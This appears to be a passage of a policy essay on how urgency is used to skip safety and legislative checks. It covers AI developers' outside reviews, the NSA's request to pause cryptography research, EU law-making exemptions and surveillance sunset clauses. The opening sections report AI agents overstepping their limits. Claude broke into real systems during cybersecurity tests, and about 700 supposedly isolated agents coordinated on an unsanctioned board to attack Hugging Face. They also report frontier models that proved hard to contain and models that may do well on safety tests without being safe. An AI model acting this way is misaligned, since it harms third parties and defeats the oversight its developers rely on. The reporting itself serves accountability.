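They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The favourable conclusion could therefore stop holding as soon as Anthropic trained a more capable model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

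The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither. However, the published risk report left out some examples that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR soon had much better access. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk had been low in July. But it also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold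 for AI that automates research.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely but not most of its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help others do the same. But it means the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

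Working with an outside reviewer, METR, has already helped Anthropic find one mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of Claude's cybersecurity tests and announced three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It had used a quick automated search so that it could disclose the incidents promptly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records. Staff found these records, which contained a fourth case, in August while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It was reasonable to search quickly first and thoroughly later, but Anthropic might not have found the gap so soon if METR had not needed the files.

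Cotra argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Even with better access, it is much harder to tell whether a model that passed them is safe, because its training may have taught it to do well on the tests.

### What the law requires before a release

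California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a very small sum for companies of this size.

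The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce serious risks. They must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the size at which these duties apply. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also calls for developers to send the Commission a safety report around the time of release and generally to use outside evaluators. The legal duties have applied to new models since August 2025, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act.

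Neither law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, and neither sets a minimum time for testing. A company could still shorten a test from months to days if it carried out the required assessments and described them honestly, although the rules make that choice more visible.

A model can be dangerous before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack, so a check tied to the release date may come too late. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and calls regular reviews of a whole company more promising than testing one model just before its launch.

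Employees seem to share the worry about internal models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

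The report gives no count of the worried employees, and people with doubts may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But many employees stand to gain from a successful share sale, so the doubts run against their financial interest. The doubts also weaken the argument from competition, because if staff at both companies think their best models are too dangerous to release, neither company can assume that the other will release its own.

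California tried a different check on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR investigated the attack in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That admission may help California, but the state still has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

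In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its records and make its managers answer questions under oath, which METR cannot do in its reviews. If OpenAI's managers cut safety work to keep up with a rival, the case may reveal it. But the case could take years, and by then the models involved will be long out of date.

### The request to stop cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption now in use. Here the NSA was using urgency to stop research rather than to hurry a product. The research was a form of verification, because people learn whether encryption is sound by trying to break it.

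On 5 December the two companies answered publicly in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said that:

- their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models
- the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public
- the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share them
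- the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries
- they would move their own systems to the newer kind of encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

In the statement, the companies argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They neither announced a pause nor mentioned a request for one.

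They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had made a similar case the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to protect systems, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that mathematical results will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause may leave defenders unaware of something an enemy has found. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

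The distinction is useful, and it suggests a smaller restriction than a pause. The companies can continue looking for weaknesses while withholding the details from people who might exploit them. The NSA's best reply is that a secret is harder to keep as more people and models work on it. An unreleased model that can find an attack is also a security risk if somebody steals it. Whether these risks outweigh the benefit of early warning depends largely on how close other countries are to the same discoveries. Here the companies use that point, which is also the first premise of the competition argument, to argue for continuing their research.

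Outsiders can hardly test either side's claim, because nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected. They cannot estimate how many systems are at risk, how much an attack would cost, or how quickly someone else might find it. The official warnings were also difficult to compare. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two could both be true if the danger is serious but mostly lies in the future, but readers cannot tell whether it is without seeing the findings.

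Outsiders can check published research much more easily. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish the details. On 30 November it published work on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption. Within days Goldwasser could say publicly that the new attack would need astronomically powerful quantum computers to threaten systems in use today. It makes sense to keep an attack secret only when it threatens real systems, but this means that outsiders are least able to check the most urgent claims.

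The NSA also has mixed interests, because it protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. A weakness that few people know about is useful for spying. But the agency has publicly urged a faster move to encryption without these weaknesses, which would eventually remove them from foreign communications too.

Some checking is possible without publication. If the companies have a complete attack, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and ask them to recover it. Recovering the key would prove that the attack works, without revealing the method. The test would not work for a discovery that makes an attack faster but still impractical, and it would show the cryptographer which algorithm is weak. A few trusted experts would therefore have to do the checking in confidence and report only how serious the problem is.

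Without an arrangement like that, the public may wait a very long time for an explanation. In the 1970s the NSA influenced the design of DES, a national encryption standard, without explaining why, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 one of its designers at IBM confirmed that the team had known of the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Critics had also complained that the keys were too short, and they were right about that. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

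The government could avoid a wait like that by setting a date now for publishing the 2026 findings or explaining why it still cannot. The second half of 2027 would be a good time, since both companies expect to have moved their own systems by then. Some details might have to stay secret after that, because other organizations will take longer to move and spies may have stored old messages that they could still decrypt.

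## How the European Commission used urgency to skip its own law-making rules

Between November 2023 and February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, skipped important checks on three sets of proposals that it considered urgent. In one case it published its evidence seven months after the proposal had become law. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called the Commission's handling of these proposals maladministration. Six days earlier the Commission had proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act, again without the usual assessment.

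### The Better Regulation rules

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt it. The Commission's checks matter because they come first, when it can still easily choose a different approach.

The Commission wrote most of these checks into its Better Regulation rules. Officials must compare options in an impact assessment if a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and there is more than one way to achieve its aim. They must also hold an online public consultation of at least 12 weeks. Separate rules of procedure give the Commission's departments at least ten working days to comment on each other's drafts, or 48 hours in urgent cases. The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central administration, can allow even less time.

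The Better Regulation rules allow exceptions for "political urgency", among other reasons, but do not define the term. If officials skip the impact assessment, they do not have to hold the public consultation either. They must instead publish an "analytical document" with the evidence and estimated costs within three months of the proposal.

There is a strong case for exempting urgent proposals from a full impact assessment. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that an assessment takes over a year on average, which is far too long in a pandemic or an energy crisis. But some assessments take less time than the average, and the rules had no option between a full assessment and a document that could come after the proposal.

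### Three urgent proposals

Civil society groups complained about all three cases. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) sets out what the Commission did and the reasons it gave.

| | Migrant smuggling | Farm policy | Corporate sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 28 November 2023 | 15 March 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
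| Reason for urgency | Smugglers' changing methods and rising migration | Widespread farmers' protests, some of them violent | Weak competitiveness and duties that would soon apply to companies |
| Main steps omitted | Impact assessment and public consultation | Impact assessment and public consultation | Impact assessment, public consultation and most of the time for departments to comment |
| Analytical document | 4½ and 5½ months later | More than nine months later | Same day |

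The farm proposal loosened environmental conditions that farmers had to meet under the EU's Common Agricultural Policy. Parliament and the Council adopted it within two months. The Commission said it was answering an "explicit request" from national leaders, but in the statement it quoted, the leaders only asked it to take work forward "as necessary" and set no date.

The protests were still a fair reason to move fast, but a poor reason to consult only the four main farming organizations, since sending environmental groups the same questions would hardly have delayed anything. The Commission said it already knew roughly what environmental groups thought and wanted to hear from those "directly concerned". Anjinho, the Ombudsman, replied that a law affecting the environment might concern environmental groups too, and that the Commission had not explained why it could not ask them in the same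 time.

The two smuggling proposals were meant to strengthen the EU's police agency, Europol, and the criminal law against smugglers. The Commission argued that urgent operational needs had left it "little or no choice" of policy, but did not explain how urgency would remove the alternatives. For the criminal-law proposal, it originally gave no reason for omitting the assessment. It also told the Ombudsman that there had been "no planning of the initiatives", although it had included them in its published work programme six weeks before proposing them. The Commission's president presented them at an international conference on the day they were proposed, which suggests that the Commission chose the date to fit the conference.

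Two years later, neither proposal had become law. The problem may still have been real, but there was enough time for an average impact assessment. Parliament eventually commissioned its own substitute assessments.

The corporate sustainability proposal, part of the Omnibus I package, weakened a directive that requires large companies to deal with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. National governments had until July 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and the first companies had to comply from July 2027. The Commission reasonably wanted to stop companies from spending money to prepare for duties the EU might soon drop.

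A postponement alone would have achieved that. The Commission proposed one on the same day, and Parliament and the Council adopted it within seven weeks. The main changes took much longer, and Parliament did not settle its negotiating position until 13 November 2025. There would have been time for at least a short assessment after the postponement passed.

The Commission's departments received the Omnibus I draft on a Friday evening and had to comment by Saturday evening. The Commission pointed out that it had held a technical meeting on Saturday morning and that every department had replied in time. But the replies were not necessarily useful, and a department's best specialist may not have been working that weekend. Giving departments the full ten working days would have delayed the proposal by about two weeks.

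### The finding of maladministration

The Ombudsman's staff inspected the Commission's files to find out who had decided to skip the assessments. For Omnibus I, they found an email in which a senior official asked for an analytical document without saying why. For the other two cases, the Commission had no written record of the decision. It argued that its political leaders had implicitly approved the exemptions by approving later steps. Without recorded reasons, it was impossible to check whether anyone had weighed the harm from delay against the value of an assessment.

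The European Climate Law, which is binding, requires the Commission to check every proposal against the EU's climate targets, whether or not it carries out an impact assessment. The Commission said it had done this for the farm and sustainability proposals, but could not produce a clear record of either check.

On 25 November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that these shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission needs discretion and sometimes has to act quickly. She mainly objected that it had used "urgency" so broadly that "any situation could in principle be considered 'urgent'" if its political leaders decided so. On its website, for example, the Commission described simplifying the sustainability rules as a "priority". A government can have a priority for five years, so calling something a priority does not show that a few months' delay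 would do much harm.

The Commission's main legal defence was that the Better Regulation rules are not binding. Anjinho replied that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules, because people rely on them, and EU courts have taken a similar view of other internal rules. Without that principle, the Commission could cite its rules as proof of good law-making and ignore them when they were inconvenient.

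She recommended that the Commission should:

- define urgency
- record who asked for each exemption, on what grounds, and who granted it
- explain the exemption publicly in the memorandum that accompanies the proposal
- keep a minimum of evidence and consultation even when it is in a hurry, and publish the evidence with the proposal.

The second remedy seems the most useful. Any definition will leave room for argument, but an official who has to sign a written reason can be questioned about it later.

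### Four criteria for urgency

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to hurry in all three cases. It also argued that Parliament and the Council must have considered the evidence sufficient, because they had adopted the proposals or brought them to an advanced stage. This argument is weak for the farm law, because both institutions voted on it seven months before they could read the analytical document.

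The reply also promised better records and public explanations. In April the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) described urgency as a need for swift action to "avert significant harm, fulfil legal obligations or seize a critical opportunity". It listed four criteria:

- an existing or expected shock or crisis
- the possible consequences of not acting immediately
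- legal deadlines
- a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

The first three can help separate good claims of urgency from bad ones, particularly if officials have to estimate the consequences of waiting. The fourth nearly cancels that benefit, because political leaders help create the political context and could announce a priority, then cite the announcement as the reason to hurry.

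The new procedure is better than the criteria because it fills much of the gap between a full assessment and almost none. The Commission now intends to carry out an impact assessment even for urgent proposals "where feasible", and to have its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of assessments, review it quickly. It will also normally invite public comments. Officials can skip these steps only in exceptional cases, and must then record and explain the exemption.

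The complainants wanted to limit urgency to well-defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. That seems too narrow, since it would exclude a sudden war or a financial crisis. Their objection to the choice of decision-maker is stronger, because the commissioner who grants exemptions is also responsible for simplification and could end up exempting his own proposals. They also objected that three months is too long to wait for evidence when Parliament and the Council can pass a law in two. *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, warned that the changes risked "entrenching political shortcuts".

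Anjinho shared several of these worries. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (published 23 June 2026), she called the reply constructive overall but found the term "political context" too vague. She also noted that the promised records seemed to cover only requests from departments, whereas in her three cases the instruction to skip the assessment had come from the top of the Commission. She closed the inquiry because she could not judge the new system until the Commission had finished revising its rules and begun to use them.

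Her review changed none of the three proposals. The Good Lobby's *Omnibus I found against EU law* (2025) welcomed the finding but acknowledged that an Ombudsman's recommendation is only advisory and could not stop Omnibus I. The farm law had by then been in force for about 18 months. But the inquiry did establish that the records were missing, which outsiders could not have discovered alone, and it led the Commission to publish criteria that people can quote against it next time. That is a worthwhile result for an advisory review, though most of it is still promises.

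### Postponing the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI cover matters such as data quality and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing both dates and changing several other parts of the Act.

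The Commission made no impact assessment. It said that the changes were "technical in nature" and left no policy options that it could meaningfully compare; it did not give urgency as the reason. This is hard to accept, because it could have compared several dates, or postponed only the duties that companies could not yet meet. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council later chose differently on several points.

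| | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Companies' duty to promote staff knowledge of AI | Replaced by encouragement from governments | Kept in a weaker form |
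| Registering systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept but simplified |
| Extra time to start marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six months | Four months |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No new ban | Banned |

The Commission had a much stronger case for postponing the high-risk rules than for skipping the assessment. The technical standards that tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements were late, and many governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could still have tried to comply without the standards, but some would have spent heavily on the wrong measures.

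The legal deadline was real too, because the old dates would have applied automatically if nobody had changed them. However, the EU had set the deadline itself, and EU institutions and national governments shared responsibility for the missing preparations. The standards had been due in April 2025. Even if the Commission had started an impact assessment of average length then, it would have finished in the spring of 2026 or later, leaving little time to pass a law by August. The Commission could still have done a shorter comparison of a few possible dates.

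The deadline also explains only part of the proposal. Companies' duty to promote staff knowledge of AI had applied since February 2025 and would not have become harder to meet in August 2026. As with Omnibus I, the Commission could have sent Parliament a short postponement first and assessed the other changes properly.

The AI proposal comes closer to meeting Anjinho's recommendations than the farm law did, but still falls short of them, although they came too late for the Commission to follow. A legal deadline is a good reason for urgency. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which contained the evidence, is dated the same day as the proposal. The Commission had received 513 responses to a four-week call for evidence on its wider digital package, and 106 from a panel of smaller companies. But it did not say in its memorandum who had decided against an impact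 assessment. It estimated that the changes would save up to €433 million, but did not estimate what people might lose if an unfair recruitment system were not subject to the rules for another 16 months.

That loss could outlast the postponement. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin to apply can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, provided it does not significantly change the design. A later start therefore probably lets more systems stay outside the rules for years, an effect that an impact assessment could have examined.

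Parliament and the Council gave the proposal more scrutiny than they had given the farm law. The EU's data protection authorities delivered a joint opinion in January 2026. The Council agreed its position on 13 March and two parliamentary committees agreed theirs five days later, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). But Parliament and the Council did not supply the missing evidence. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* argued that the Commission should have assessed the effects before making the proposal, and that by the last stage of negotiations it was too late to do so.

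The ban on AI-made sexual images, which also covers child sexual abuse material, was more obviously urgent. Apps that "undress" people in photographs were already harming victims, and each month of delay meant more victims. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament and the Council added the ban themselves. The Commission noted in its April document that neither institution now assesses the effects of its own major amendments.

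The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law was published on 24 July, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. By choosing fixed dates, Parliament and the Council gave companies certainty and stopped the Commission from deciding when the high-risk rules begin. But the public must wait until December 2027 for these rules, even if the standards are ready sooner. If the standards are late again, companies could make the same argument for another postponement.

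The Commission may not need to claim urgency next time. In its April document, it promises a lighter review for "targeted initiatives", which make existing laws more efficient without significantly changing their aims, and it could easily describe a proposal like this one that way. The Commission says such proposals will still get an impact assessment suited to their likely effects, which would be an improvement on November 2025, but Anjinho could not yet tell how it would apply the distinction.

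## Powers that were meant to expire

The European Ombudsman could criticize the Commission for skipping its checks, but she could not make Parliament and the Council vote again on the farm law. Under a sunset clause, people who want to keep a power must win a second vote. A legislature that acts weeks after a terrorist attack can only guess whether a new power will help. By the time it votes again, perhaps four years later, there should be some evidence of how often the power was used and what resulted.

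A sunset clause can also make a hasty law easier to pass, because legislators who would reject the law as a permanent measure may accept it as a temporary one. Suppose a bad law would do 100 units of harm if it lasted indefinitely and 20 if it ended after four years. A legislator who votes for it because of the end date expects to avoid 80 units. But if lawmakers renew nine in ten such laws without proper review, the expected harm is 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 92, and the end date avoids only 8 units on average.

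Supporters of a temporary power can use its expiry date as a deadline to rush the renewal, just as they rushed the original law.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House approved the final bill by 357 to 66 the day after it was introduced. The Senate approved it by 98 to 1 a day later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October. Much of the urgency was real, since nobody knew whether more attackers were already in the country.

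The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006) lists 16 provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Other provisions had no end date, including one on searches that the police reveal only afterwards. The division was not very consistent. Intelligence investigators gained wider powers, with an end date, to record whom people called or emailed, while the police gained similar powers permanently.

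Section 215 became the most controversial of the temporary provisions. It let the government ask a special court to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" for a terrorism or intelligence investigation. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists most of the section's successive end dates.

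| When Congress acted | New end date | Change to section 215 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 | Created |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Some new safeguards |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
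| June 2015, a day after it lapsed | 15 December 2019 | Ban on bulk collection |
| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None |

Seven of the nine extensions only postponed the expiration date, and Congress put two of those into spending bills. In March 2006, Congress also made 14 of the original 16 provisions permanent.

The evidence Congress had in 2006 was badly incomplete. Officials said they had used section 215 sparingly. Eleven weeks after the renewal, the secret court approved using it to collect the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone.

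The sunset clause forced Congress to vote again but did not require members to learn what they were voting on, and most knew little more at the next renewals. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes what they could see. Only the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court's order. Other members could read a five-page paper in a secure room but could not take their notes away. The paper said that the programme covered "substantially all" calls handled by the companies, but did not explain how section 215 could authorize that. Before the vote of May 2011, the House intelligence committee did not offer even this paper to the whole House.

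### What the telephone records achieved

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. Senators from both parties then asked the oversight board, an independent agency, to examine it.

The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Starting from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, an analyst could see its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had called 40 others, one search could reach 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 people.

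The board found that the programme had "shown minimal value" against terrorism. It knew of no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The government offered twelve success stories, and the board examined all of them:

- In six, including plots against the New York subway and stock exchange, the records mostly repeated what the FBI had found by other means.
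- In five, they helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection.
- In one, they led the FBI to Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He had not planned an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

Officials also cited the case of one of the September 11 hijackers, as they had to Congress before the renewals. He had phoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA did not know where he was calling from. The board replied that the government already knew the number in Yemen, so it could have asked the telephone companies for calls to that number alone. The CIA had also known that the man had a US visa but did not tell the FBI.

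The board looked at real investigations and found that the FBI usually already had the information the programme provided. This was stronger evidence against the programme than seven years without a success, because a safeguard against rare disasters can be worth having even if it is never needed. Some officials made that argument when they compared the programme to fire insurance. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme.

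The board could not have produced this report in time for the earlier votes because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012.

### Why Congress changed the law in 2015

Disclosure, a court ruling and the expiry date all contributed to the reform, and comparing three votes gives some idea of how much each mattered.

In May 2011, when section 215 was due to expire and the public did not know about the programme, Congress renewed the section unchanged for four years. By November 2014 the programme was public knowledge and the board had reported, but the next expiry date was more than six months away. A reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate that month, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. In June 2015, when the programme was public knowledge and the deadline was immediate, the Senate passed a similar reform by 67 to 32.

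In the meantime, on 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court had ruled that section 215 did not authorize the programme. ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds PATRIOT Act Authority* (2015) notes that the court declined to stop the collection at once because the section was about to expire. The ruling must have made a plain extension harder to defend. An election had also changed the Senate's membership, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

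Still, the deadline probably mattered a great deal. In 2014 defenders of the programme could keep it by blocking the bill, but by June 2015 blocking the bill meant losing section 215 altogether, so many of them preferred a reformed version. The deadlines of 2010 and 2011 had achieved nothing by themselves, though, so disclosure also seems to have been necessary.

The new law, the USA FREEDOM Act, let the old programme run for 180 days and then banned it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). After that the companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected with a suspicious number. The replacement was not much more useful. It led to a single significant investigation between 2015 and 2019, according to Setzer (2020) in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. The NSA stopped using it in 2019.

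Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, though without allowing amendments, according to the campaign group EFF. The day after the lapse, the Senate instead passed a 77-day extension (Congressional Record, 2020). The two chambers never agreed, and in May House leaders dropped a vote after President Donald Trump threatened a veto. The lapse resulted more from this disagreement than from careful review, though the programme's poor record made it easier to accept. Investigators could still use the old powers in investigations that began before the lapse.

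### Section 702

A larger surveillance power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed in June 2026. It let agencies collect a foreigner's messages from American companies without an individual court order, as long as the foreigner was abroad. Agencies had about 350,000 such targets in 2025. They also collected the targets' messages with Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

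Congress created section 702 in 2008 with an end date and renewed it several times. In June 2026 a procedural vote failed in the Senate. The House then rejected a short extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 198 votes to 218 (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

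Collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire, as do the companies' duty to cooperate and their protection from lawsuits. The court reportedly approved the latest round for a year in March 2026. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to an estimate quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

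In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general warned Congress that delay would endanger lives. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) objects in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Democratic majority arriving in January would probably reform the law. The question was still open in early December.

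Losing section 702 completely could pose a serious danger, since the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it. That is a reason to act before 17 March, but it doesn't require acting before Christmas, because the new Congress meets on 3 January and will have about ten weeks. That is a short time for a divisive bill, so supporters can reasonably argue for starting now, though they have a weaker case for putting the renewal in a bill that members cannot easily reject.

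The approach of earlier deadlines may have done some good. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, while the bureau had to persuade Congress to renew the law. The 2024 renewal also wrote the FBI's approval rules into law. In 2025 the number rose by about a third, to 7,413, which officials called a slight increase.

### Who has to act to keep the power

Three other arrangements show how much depends on who makes the decision to renew.

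| Power | Who must act to keep it | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president | Every year | Some have lasted for decades |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | The House of Commons | Every six months, for up to two years | Most temporary powers ended by March 2022 |
| Orders to keep US power plants open | The energy secretary | At least every 90 days | Repeated renewals, until a court rejected the first order |

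Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. Most long-lasting emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, so renewal may be sensible even though the word "emergency" no longer fits.

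The Act also requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but Congress largely ignored this duty for four decades. Originally, a majority in both houses could end an emergency without the president's approval. After the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress changed the law so that the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, but only because President Joe Biden signed the resolution.

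Britain let MPs, who did not hold the emergency powers, decide whether to renew them. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. The original bill had a two-year limit, and ministers added six-monthly renewal votes under pressure from MPs. The Commons approved the first renewal by 330 votes to 24, after a 90-minute debate, and the second by 484 to 76.

MPs had to accept or reject all the temporary powers together. One power let police detain people who might be infectious, and prosecutors had found that every charge they reviewed under it was wrong. An MP who wanted to end that power also had to vote against measures that helped hospitals and courts keep working. The votes did not cover the lockdowns, because ministers had imposed those under a public health law from 1984. The two-year limit worked better than the votes, and most of the remaining temporary powers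 expired on time, while the American authorizations for Covid products continued for years.

### Ninety days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. If an order may conflict with environmental rules, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The department renewed the order repeatedly and issued similar orders for plants in several other states. Officials cited the risk of shortages and, in part, growing demand from data centres. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of running Campbell at about $80 million by the end of September 2025.

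The first order had some justification, because a closed plant is hard to reopen and a short delay left time to check the figures before deciding. But Michigan's regulators had approved the closure in 2022, so there had already been three years to check them. Growth in data centres over the next decade is a reason to build power plants and lines, but it does not create an emergency in any particular 90 days.

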